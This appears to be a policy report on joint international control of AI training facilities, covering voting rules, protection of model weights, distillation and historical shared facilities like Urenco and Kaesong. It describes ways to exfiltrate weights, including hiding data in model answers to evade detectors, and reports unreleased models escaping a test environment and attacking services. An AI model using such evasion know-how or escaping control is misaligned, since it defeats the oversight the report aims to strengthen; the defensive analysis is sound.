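Intelsat's 60-day rule is another way to break a deadlock, but 60 days is twice as long as a month-long training run, so a shorter deadline would suit AI better. However, if the threshold drops after the deadline, the lower threshold soon becomes the real one. If a run needed five votes at first and four after two weeks, four states that wanted it would wait, and the fifth could delay the run but not veto it.

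The members could instead agree that a disputed run goes ahead at a tenth of its planned size, which might produce evidence that settles the dispute. But states would soon learn to ask for ten times the compute they wanted, so the members would need to agree on the smaller size in advance. They would also have to rule out this compromise when the dispute was about the method itself, since a small experiment might prove that a dangerous idea works.

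### Plan A and the missing procedure

The AI Futures Project's Plan A has no voting rule and leaves governments to bargain over each disputed experiment. In the scenario, this bargaining leads to a worldwide ban on training methods that a "majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)" consider unsafe.

The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this is only half a deal, because Plan A leaves the outcome to the balance of power and adds a threat to destroy much of the world's computing power if talks fail. The reviewer asks whether the plan is to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Agreements normally narrow what the parties can bargain over. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is meant to produce different results from those the stronger country could impose.

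The reviewer doubts that the gap is an accident. A procedure that satisfied the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Giving other countries the deciding vote would not help if neither power was willing to be outvoted. Without a procedure, there is also little reason to expect governments to make the wise decisions they make in the scenario, such as the long pause in the mid-2030s. The reviewer adds that a detailed procedure might create bad incentives of its own, but that leaving out the details only prevents anyone from finding those incentives in advance.

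A scenario co-author, replying for the AI Futures Project, defended the loose structure. Governments would have to muddle through case by case, but the co-author thought this would still be better than the present situation.

The reviewer answered that the loose structure could stop governments from signing. They would be trading an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from a rival that could cripple their economy, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it could gain by provoking a shutdown that hurt both. Chinese leaders might worry that an unstable American president would start a shutdown on impulse.

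No procedure can make two equal powers agree, because any rule that leaves both in control gives each a veto. But the reviewer's complaint still has merit, because a procedure can settle in advance what happens while they disagree. In the scenario, the two governments dispute a Chinese company's plan for models that keep learning on the job. An independent panel could have 30 days to answer a narrow question, such as whether anyone can still test a model reliably once it changes after release. If the governments still disagreed, the experiment would not run on the machines, and neither president would need to threaten anything.

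China would lose that dispute by default, and the United States would lose others. Both would accept such a rule more easily if each expected to request approval about as often as it objected to the other's requests. The United States has more of the leading companies, so at first it would probably submit more requests and have more of them refused.

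## Trained model weights as a way around joint control

A state that loses the vote on a new training run may still have a copy of the model from the last one. Keys, inspectors and voting rules apply only to the facility's own chips. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips anywhere, without anyone else's approval.

### Why running a model takes so few chips

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 2 terabytes. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could barely hold it, and 32, about a rack of equipment, would leave some room for the calculations. If the facility trained the model on a million chips, running a copy would take about one chip for every 31,000 used in training.

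Training needs so many chips because it has to process an enormous amount of data within months. Answering a question only requires passing a short text through weights that no longer change.

Engineers can often round the weights to half a byte each with little loss of ability. The model would then take up 1 terabyte and fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

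A single copy would not make a country powerful, so Goldstein and Salib would also divide the compute for running the model. But limits on home compute strict enough to prevent training still allow a state to run many copies. In the earlier example, the United States keeps 7.5 of the world's 100 units and China keeps 1.5. If each copy needs 32 chips, the American reserve could run about 30,000 copies and the Chinese reserve about 6,000. A state could run more on chips it had hidden from inspectors.

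A copy would also help its owner build a better model. By the earlier estimate, a hidden project that had to repeat all the facility's research could need 18 years if algorithms did not improve. With a copy of the weights, it would start from the finished model. IFP expects foreign governments to make a special effort to steal any American model that can do AI research by itself, because they could use it to automate the training of their own models.

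Once a state had copied the weights, the other members could not get the copy back, and it would not expire as a licence to use chips does. The state could delete its copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a drive in a safe. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the other members might never find out.

A stolen copy of a model's weights loses value as better models appear. IFP estimates that Chinese models and models whose weights anyone can download are about eight months behind the best American ones, so a thief today would gain roughly an eight-month advantage. But a stolen model would stay near the frontier throughout an agreed pause.

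### How long a copy would take to leave

The time needed to send the model over a network is its size divided by the rate at which data can leave the building. At 1 megabyte per second, 2 terabytes would take

2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> bytes per second = 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> seconds,

or 23 days. The table also shows how many answers the facility could send its users at each rate, if an answer averages 2,000 bytes, or about 350 words.

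| Outgoing data per second | Time to send the model | Answers per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 megabytes | 83 minutes | 200,000 |
| 1 megabyte | 23 days | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes | 6.3 years | 5 |
| 3 kilobytes | 21 years | 1 or 2 |

The first row roughly matches the site in an earlier example, whose 200,000 chips answered 17 billion requests a day. Someone could copy the model out of a site that busy in an afternoon. Rounding the weights to half a byte each would halve all the times in the table.

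*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) recommends a hardware-enforced limit on outgoing data, which would hold even if every alarm failed. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. To save capacity, the paper suggests summarising results inside the protected area and removing the model's reasoning from its answers.

Plan A relies on a similar limit. According to Astral Codex Ten, the connections would be so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives. For a 2-terabyte model, that means capping the connection at about 3 kilobytes per second. But Plan A is also meant to make its models available to everyone in the world, and at that speed a site could send only one or two answers a second.

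The searches matter as much as the limit, because a drive smaller than a phone can hold 2 terabytes. The file's size does give some protection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a file that large or read it out over the telephone.

A thief who controlled the computers could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect this. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. A separate computer given the seed can repeat the calculation and predict nearly every token, so altered answers can be detected. Because computers round numbers slightly differently, the predictions are not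 exact, and a thief could still hide a little data.

In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced what a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. However, their example has about a terabyte of traffic a day, and the busy site in the table sends about 35 terabytes. At that site, a 200-fold slowdown would lengthen the theft from 83 minutes to 12 days.

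*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that operators can run after every answer without accumulating false alarms. It quickly caught simulated thieves who did not know the seed. Some who did know it escaped detection for at least 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. That rate may be too slow to steal a whole model, but it would be enough to leak a small secret such as an encryption key.

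### Four policies for the finished model

The members would have to decide who gets the weights before they trained anything valuable. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Who could run the model alone | Protection while the model runs | Cost in speed and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets a copy | Every member | None against members | None |
| Weights stay on site and members buy access | Nobody, unless the host seizes the site | Guards, searches and limits on outgoing data | Fewer answers and less privacy for users |
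| Members split the encrypted weights | Nobody while the weights are locked | None from the splitting itself | Delay whenever someone must unlock them |
| The model runs across several states | Nobody, unless one state obtains the other parts | No site has the whole model | Slow answers, and one failed site stops the rest |

### Giving every member a copy

Goldstein and Salib's joint lab would follow the first policy. Each country would run the model on its own chips, close to its own users, and neither would see the other's questions. American and Chinese spies would have no reason to steal a model that both governments already had.

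Outsiders would still have a reason to steal the weights, and each additional copy would give them another place to try. If each copy had a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 10 percent with two copies and 37 percent with nine.

The members would also lose joint control over how the model was used. Each could remove the model's safety restrictions, adapt it for cyberattacks or use it to design a successor at home. A member could leave the agreement the day after a release and take everything the facility had produced. This policy suits states that worry more about falling behind each other than about the technology.

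### Keeping the weights on site and selling access

Under the second policy, governments and companies would send questions to the facility and get answers back, as customers of AI companies do now. The members could refuse dangerous requests and withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, describes buildings designed for this purpose. RAND would divide each system into isolated parts and join some of them with links that carry data in only one direction. It believes builders could start now with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connections to the outside, software that operators can't readily change, and restricted access to the building. RAND therefore recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

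IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a first working example and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. Both are small compared with the cost of a million chips. Members that had paid for a frontier model would find the loss of usefulness harder to accept than the expense, because they would want their companies and citizens to use the model.

Governments would also hesitate to send their most sensitive questions to a building with a rival's staff inside. A member that depended on the service would be vulnerable if the others threatened to cut it off. It might want a guaranteed share of the answers that only a vote could take away.

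### Splitting the encrypted weights

The third policy, Forethought's, would let any six of the nine founders unlock the model. One way to do this is to encrypt the weights with a single key and split the key among the founders using a standard technique called secret sharing.

In the simplest version, it takes any two of several people to recover the key. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each person a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two people can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person alone learns nothing, since a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If the rule requires six people, the line is replaced by a more complicated curve that takes six points to determine.

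Under this rule, the United States would have to persuade five other founders before it could use a model it had seized. But any six of the other eight founders, such as Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan, could unlock the weights without the United States. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 28 leave out the United States.

This does not match the plan's voting rules, under which nobody could lawfully release the weights over an American objection. Six small founders with about 11 percent of the votes could still have the technical means to release them, if they also obtained the encrypted file.

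An American government would probably notice this and ask for a veto. The members could give it one by splitting the key in two stages. The United States would hold one half, and any five of the other eight founders could produce the other half. The United States could then block access by withholding its half. In a facility shared with China, the United States and China could each hold one part, and the other members could share a third part.

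The delay would be small if the members unlocked the model only a few times a year. In a large data center, though, machines fail every day and must reload the weights when they restart. Operators would soon want to save time by keeping the full key on site, where a thief could take it.

### Why splitting does not protect a running model

To produce an answer, the chips multiply numbers derived from the user's question by the model's weights, which must be unencrypted. Once six founders have unlocked the model, its unencrypted weights stay in the memory of machines in some country's territory for as long as anyone is using it. For a popular model, that might be around the clock. The weights must also be unencrypted during training, when the chips change them at every step.

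Cryptographers can compute on encrypted numbers, but this is far slower than ordinary computing. A more practical approach is to decrypt the weights only inside the chip, where the rest of the computer can't read them. Thiergart and colleagues would require this, along with protection against tampering wherever unencrypted weights exist. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to keep their memory private, and that chipmakers don't design such features to withstand physical attack. A host that had seized the building could attack the chips physically.

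Splitting the decryption key is still useful if the other members can cut the power. AI chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, so the host would be left with the encrypted file and would need five other founders to open it. To avoid this, the host would have to save an unencrypted copy before the power went off.

### Running one model across several states

The fourth policy avoids this weakness because no site ever has all the weights. Each state would hold some of the model's layers and pass its results to the next, as in the split training runs described earlier.

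If three states form a ring with 5,000 kilometres of cable between each pair, a signal takes 25 milliseconds per leg, so each token needs at least 75 milliseconds of travel. Transmission alone would take 38 seconds for a 500-token answer, and 25 minutes for a model that reasoned for 20,000 tokens before answering. With nine states the same distance apart, these times would rise to almost two minutes and 75 minutes. The chips could work on other people's questions while they wait. The policy would suit scientific work that can run overnight much better than conversation.

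Every state could also block any answer, since the model stops if any site stops. If each site worked 99 percent of the time and failures were independent, three sites would all be working 97 percent of the time, and nine sites 91 percent.

The sites would need fast connections, which a thief could also use. Suppose each site passes on 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Generating just two answers at once, each at 500 tokens per second, would require 32 megabytes per second. A spy at one site who could divert a link that fast could send out that site's third of the weights in less than six hours.

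Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each protected group of machines in a single building and forbid network connections between groups. Data that exceeds the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They admit that this may rule out training across distant sites, and offer the speculative alternative of having couriers carry updates between sites once a day. Daily deliveries could not support a model split across countries so that data has to cross several borders to produce each word.

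### What staff carry home

People would leave the facility knowing some of what it had produced. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI developers could protect the methods and design knowledge behind their models. It finds these much harder to contain than weights, because they exist in code, documents and conversations, and a good idea may take only minutes to explain.

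Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite about the same pace of algorithmic progress as Scher and colleagues, with the compute needed halving every eight months. At that rate, someone who returned to China after two years at the facility might know methods that cut the requirement to an eighth. China's 1.5 units at home could then do the work of 12. China would not catch up with the facility, which would have the same methods, but it could reproduce today's best model much sooner. The eightfold gain is an upper limit, because much of the progress comes from published research.

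Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked security specialists which threats were most realistic. The specialists rated spying through people as highly feasible at every level of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable governments. This includes both recruited agents and careless talk at conferences and parties. Shared facilities have long had this problem. In the 1970s, a metallurgist working for a subcontractor took centrifuge designs from the European uranium-enrichment company Urenco.

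The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people know the whole method. At the strictest of the five levels that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas. Researchers would find this restriction especially difficult, because progress in AI often comes from combining ideas from several areas. Staff may also have to live on site and give up travel. Few of the specialists denied the danger or the expense, but they disagreed about whether such measures were worth it.

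A joint facility would also deliberately bring rival experts together. Goldstein and Salib welcome this and think ideas should flow freely between American and Chinese researchers, because their proposed lab is meant to let both countries advance together. But if the members wanted to slow AI, the same conversations would strengthen the programmes they had agreed to hold back. The members could let mixed crews run the machines but give each research area to a small team, although each government would then know less about what the other's experts were doing.

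### Imitating a model from its answers

A state that cannot get the weights can still train its own model on the answers of the facility's model, a technique called distillation. AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It warned that the resulting models were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges in under three months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

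By September the total was far higher, at nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to a new Anthropic report described in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic attributed 151 million of the exchanges to Alibaba. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, but the operators of some campaigns found ways to make the model reveal the reasoning itself.

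Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but the US government has made similar accusations. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. The agencies conclude that distillation has made the companies' development much faster and cheaper.

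It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's role in the wider Chinese industry. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation could add about seven months to the US lead. The companies behind such an estimate have an interest in a high figure, but even half of it would be substantial compared with a total lead of about eight months.

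A limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent distillation. If the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report averaged 2,000 bytes, they came to 32 gigabytes. A 10-kilobyte-per-second connection could transfer that in 37 days, but would take more than six years to transfer the weights. Even exchanges ten times as long would take only about a year.

Members of a joint facility would have a right to use the model, so they would not need fake accounts. A government could save the answers it received and train a model on them at home. The treaty could forbid this, but the other members would struggle to tell whether a large number of programming questions came from many programmers or from one training project.

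The American agencies recommend watching for unusual patterns of use and subtly altering the answers sent to suspected accounts. A company can do that to a customer it distrusts, but in a facility shared by governments, one member would be secretly giving another worse answers, and a false suspicion could cause a crisis. Members would be safer if they openly agreed on a limit to how many answers each could get and withheld the model's reasoning from everyone.

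Limits on home compute would also help. IFP argues that a small model learns less from a much larger one, so a state with few chips gains less from distillation. This protection weakens if the facility produces small, efficient models that a member could imitate with the chips it has.

### Security standards and how far laboratories meet them

In 2024, RAND set out five security levels for model weights, each describing the attackers that a system could probably stop. These levels have since become the usual standard.

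| Level | Attackers it could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. Lapses still occur at that level. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on the day the company announced its limited release. They could use the model, which is less serious than taking its weights. IFP believes well-resourced governments can already steal weights and companies can't prevent it.

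Older data center rules offer limited help. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most widely used were not written with AI training in mind. Among other gaps, they do not define model weights or partly trained models as critical data. The US standards agency NIST issued a draft on the subject, Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

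The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, members of a task force of security experts from AI companies, government and the data center industry. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They focus on buildings, chips and staff vetting because these can't be added quickly.

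Security Level 5 (SL5) may come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, AI will be able to automate AI research before companies reach SL5. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back on security, and *Securing AI from exfiltration* observes that their security teams try to avoid slowing development. It also notes that most known frontier Chinese models are open for anyone to download, so Chinese developers may have little experience of guarding weights.

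The model itself might also steal the weights. In July 2026, according to IFP, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment together, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, and expect many of the same defences to work against it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes, drawing on RAND's work, that preventing a foreign state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. A national project can get that help from its own intelligence services. In a joint facility, the governments best able to protect the weights would also be the most likely to steal them, and their citizens would already be inside. Neither the United States nor China would accept the other's word that its engineers were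 trustworthy.

Joint control has one advantage here, because each side would want to watch the other. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models, and at a joint site one could be American and the other Chinese. A thief would then need to recruit someone from each country. For connections between sites that do not handle the weights directly, they require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers. If one supplier were American and the other Chinese, the data would stay secret unless both devices failed. However, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link from a determined government.

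## How earlier jointly run facilities fared under political strain

Governments have shared uranium plants, factories and a space station, though rival states have never guarded a trained model together. Four of these shared facilities came under serious political strain, with very different results.

| Facility | Who could act alone | Main strain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco: uranium plants in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands | Each host, in applying the security rules | A worker took secret designs in the 1970s | The company survived, but the designs spread |
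| Eurodif: a uranium plant in France | France | Iran's revolution in 1979 | The plant kept running, but Iran got no uranium |
| Kaesong: an industrial park in North Korea | The South could leave and the North could seize | A nuclear test and a rocket launch in 2016 | It closed within two days and the North took the assets |
| International Space Station | Nobody for long | Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 | It is still running |

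### Urenco's unanimous committee

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the type that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to about 3.5 percent for most power stations and about 93 percent for weapons. Urenco enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, much as the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model.

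Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to pool their centrifuge work in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The treaty gives each government one vote on a Joint Committee that must decide everything unanimously (UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The committee approves the sites of major plants, any transfer of the technology outside the three countries, and the rules for protecting secrets.

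Managers run the uranium business, and the governing body does not vote on each batch. A group of experts convened by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, reported in 2005 that this division of responsibility had never disrupted the plants. A joint AI facility would work in a similar way if its members did not vote on routine computing jobs.

The partners were slow to depend on each other. Each had already spent heavily on its own centrifuge, so in 1974 they agreed to keep developing the designs separately. They had planned to invest equally in every plant, but the host country's share rose to two-thirds and later to 90 percent. Through the 1980s each country could still design, build and run centrifuges by itself.

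In 1993, Urenco divided its work among its member countries, putting plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A member can leave the treaty on a year's notice and would probably keep its existing plant running, according to the IAEA's experts. But it would struggle to make new centrifuges. Such dependence restrains a partner that wants to expand over many years, but it would do little to stop a compute facility's host that needed its existing chips for only a month.

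### How Khan got the designs

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took Urenco's designs. He joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972 and visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He had no official clearance for the visit, but his employers consented to it and to many others.

All three governments should have approved Khan's access. The treaty required this for any citizen of a fourth country, according to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a file in Britain's national archives. Nobody told the joint body about him, and a security officer later had to retire because of it. Khan spent 16 days translating details of the German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and a witness saw him with a writing pad in the production area.

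His employer moved him off the centrifuge work in 1975, and he returned to Pakistan that year. The other partners learned much later how serious the breach was. Norman Lamont, a British minister, told parliament in June 1979 that the Joint Committee had discussed the case the week before. He said the three governments had agreed on the security rules but each applied them on its own territory (Hansard, *HC Deb 27 June 1979 vol 969 cc261-3W*, 1979). The following January, an MP asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain. The prime minister replied that she had received the Dutch report in confidence and could not discuss its findings (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*, 1980).

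The published version of that report stated that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had taken secret data or passed it on, according to the Dutch website Kernenergie in Nederland. The secret version showed that he had been able to copy an advanced centrifuge, the 4M, which the version for the Dutch parliament did not mention. Pakistan used the stolen technology in its weapons programme and later helped Iran to build centrifuges, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

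Unanimous voting did not help, because the partners never voted on Khan's access. In an AI facility, a mixed security office could issue every pass and report each breach to all the members at once. A four-year delay would be far worse there, because AI methods go out of date so quickly that the thief would have used the stolen ones long before the partners heard of the theft.

### Sealed machines

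Urenco has since made its technology harder to copy. The Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco and a French nuclear company own equally, holds all the secret knowledge of how to design and make the centrifuges, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It supplies centrifuges to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", so the operators can run them but don't learn how to build them. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges this a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it.

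A country can own a million AI chips and still be unable to make one, so chips already have the protection that sealing gives a centrifuge design. The leaks to worry about at a joint AI facility are therefore those of models and training methods. Sealing a machine also doesn't stop someone who seizes it from using it. A black-box centrifuge enriches uranium for whoever controls the building, at least until it breaks. Shared locks on chips would have to prevent such use after a seizure, which Urenco's seals were never meant to do.

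### Britain's request in 2026

Urenco faced a different sort of strain in June 2026, when Britain formally asked it to help make fuel for military reactors. British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty forbids Urenco from making such uranium for weapons but does not mention submarines, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out. Outside the partnership, the treaty bans only commercial use of the technology, so Britain could build a separate military plant.

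The panel finds that the treaties give the other governments no explicit power to refuse Britain the centrifuges. They could still block the supply through their representatives' votes inside ETC, but the panel expects them to let it go ahead. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, the Dutch foreign minister, Berendsen (2026), told parliament that Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence when the partners founded Urenco, and that the company was obliged to cooperate. The German government had made no public statement when the panel wrote.

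Britain's partners are its allies, and the Dutch cabinet thinks the British plan will add to their common security. Neither the United States nor China could accept a similar gap in an AI treaty so easily. If the treaty covered only commercial training, or only the joint site, a member could lawfully use what its engineers had learned at the site in a military project at home.

### Eurodif and the partner without a plant

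France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran shared a uranium enrichment plant in France through the Eurodif consortium. Each country was entitled to enriched uranium in proportion to its investment. France alone held the sensitive technology and managed the plant.

Iran lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 and paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. It held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company. According to an American government report described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, which owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran therefore owned 10 percent of Eurodif and could buy 10 percent of its output.

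Iran has never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif, but Iran broke the agreement first. In June 1979, after the revolution, the new government announced that it was abandoning its nuclear programme and would stop buying enriched uranium, according to a summary of the French court case *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. It also stopped its payments. The French side sued for damages and asked the courts to freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan, according to the report of *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*.

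Iran eventually got most of its original investment back, according to the IAEA's experts. It also kept its shares, but these gave it no control over the plant. A French text reposted by the website Akhbarboom describes a 1991 settlement that left Iran with no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium. Iran could attend meetings of Eurodif's supervisory board through Sofidif and collect its dividends.

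A change of government can turn a willing member into one that rejects the whole project. The host then keeps a working plant while the former member argues its case in the host's courts. China would be in roughly Iran's position if it bought shares in Forethought's proposed AI project, since it would host none of the data centers.

Even the friendly partners had limited influence. When Eurodif needed to replace its ageing technology with centrifuges, they could take part in the broad decision but could not see a detailed assessment of the technical risks. The IAEA's experts note that the partners had to rely on France's confidential judgement. A vote on a training run would be worth little to a state that had to rely on another state's judgement in the same way.

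Economics caused trouble too. Italy built fewer reactors than planned but still had to pay for its share of the uranium, so it tried to renegotiate. Members of an AI facility might have the same problem if cheaper methods left them with expensive chips they no longer wanted.

### Kaesong's closure in two days

The Kaesong industrial complex was the shortest-lived of the four ventures, and its owners were the strongest rivals. It stood in North Korea, 10 kilometres from the border. More than 120 South Korean manufacturers employed over 50,000 North Korean workers there, according to *The Shutdown of the Joint North/South Korean Kaesong Industrial Complex* (Manyin, 2016). *Closing the Kaesŏng Industrial Zone* (Frank and Clément) calls it the last tangible result of the first inter-Korean summit, held in 2000.

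North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 6 January 2016 and launched a satellite on 7 February. Three days later South Korea announced that it would close the Kaesong Industrial Complex. On 11 February the South Korean companies there sent one truck each to collect their goods, and the North Korean workers stayed away, according to North Korean Economy Watch's *2016 closure of the Kaesong Industrial Complex* (2016). Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea expels South Koreans from industrial zone, seizes assets* reports that the same day North Korea expelled every South Korean from the complex, put the area under military control and cut two hotlines between the governments.

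The South Koreans could take only their personal belongings. North Korea announced that it was seizing everything else, "including machinery, raw materials and goods", in a statement quoted by DW. South Korea's unification minister called the seizure illegal, according to Rappler's *South Korea warns North illegal asset freeze*, but he had no means of getting the machinery back.

According to the ministry's announcement in the International Trade Compliance Update's *South Korea shuts down Gaesong Industrial Complex* (2016), South Korea's government and companies had invested 1.019 trillion won in the complex, or about $930 million at the exchange rate used there. The complex had brought North Korea $120 million in cash in 2015. North Korea seized property that had cost less than eight times that amount, and lost the companies that had made the property profitable.

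North and South Korea both gave up something of value over a quarrel that had nothing to do with their jointly run factories. The United States and China might similarly close a joint AI facility because of a crisis over Taiwan, even if both had kept every rule on training. The host would also have a much stronger incentive to seize the facility than North Korea had, because a million AI chips can train a model for anyone with electricity and skilled engineers, while factories are worth little without customers or suppliers.

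Kaesong also shows how fast an orderly withdrawal can fail. South Korea chose when to leave and still left most of its equipment behind. If members of an AI facility agreed to allow several months for removing their chips, they would need the host's cooperation throughout, when relations were at their worst.

### The space station that nobody could run alone

The United States and Russia have kept the International Space Station running through a severe breakdown in their relations. Each partner controls the hardware it supplied, with control centers in Houston for the American segment and Moscow for the Russian one. Neither segment can operate independently, according to NASA's *The International Space Station*.

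Engines on the Russian segment and Russian cargo ships raise the International Space Station's orbit and steer it away from debris. American gyroscopes normally control its orientation, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. American solar panels supply extra power to the Russian segment. The crews also depend on each other, because neither is trained to run the other's equipment without help on board. The station was not designed to be taken apart, and separating the segments would be difficult and dangerous.

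After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of Russia's space agency, threatened to reconsider the existence of the International Space Station if American actions remained hostile. The agency also made a video in which Russian cosmonauts detached their segment and left an American astronaut behind, according to *ISS Cooperation Still Standing, But Will it Survive Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* Physics World's *Future of the International Space Station unclear* reports that Russia announced later that year that it intended to leave the project.

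Russia stayed in the International Space Station partnership. In July 2026 it agreed with the United States to operate the station together through 2030, two years longer than it had previously accepted, although air leaks had recently strained relations between their space agencies (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)). In October the head of the Russian agency said that the two countries had also extended the programme in which each country's crews fly on the other's spacecraft. A Russian deputy prime minister mentioned talks about keeping the station until 2032, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* (2026).

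Mutual dependence probably explains much of why cooperation on the space station lasted. The Space Review's *Persistent cooperation on the space station* notes that Russia and Western countries were quickly ending their other joint work in space, including commercial launches and a European-Russian mission to Mars. They kept the station, which neither side could continue alone. But the station also has little military value, so neither side was giving up much security by staying.

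NASA has meanwhile been reducing its dependence on Russia. In September 2025 an American cargo ship, SpaceX's Dragon, fired its engines for about five minutes and raised the low point of the station's orbit by about a mile (NASA, 2025). *SpaceX Dragon cargo capsule boosts ISS higher above Earth in key test* (2025) links such tests to Russia's possible departure as early as 2028. Replacing all of Russia's contribution would take far more hardware and money.

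A data center would be easier to make self-sufficient than a space station, since its host could replace a neighbour's electricity without launching anything into orbit. The members would therefore have to depend on each other for something that takes years to replace, and check regularly that nobody was secretly building a substitute.

### A uranium consortium with Iran

In 2025, negotiators from the United States and Iran considered joint ownership in a much less friendly case. They discussed a regional consortium in which Iran and some of its Arab neighbours would enrich uranium together, but Iran insisted on keeping enrichment on its own soil.

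Iran proposed a joint uranium enrichment project with France in 2006, but French officials said no such negotiations were taking place (Bellona, 2006). The Arms Control Association has considered Eurodif as a possible model for an Iranian plant under foreign control, but thought Iran's own experience with Eurodif would be the biggest obstacle.

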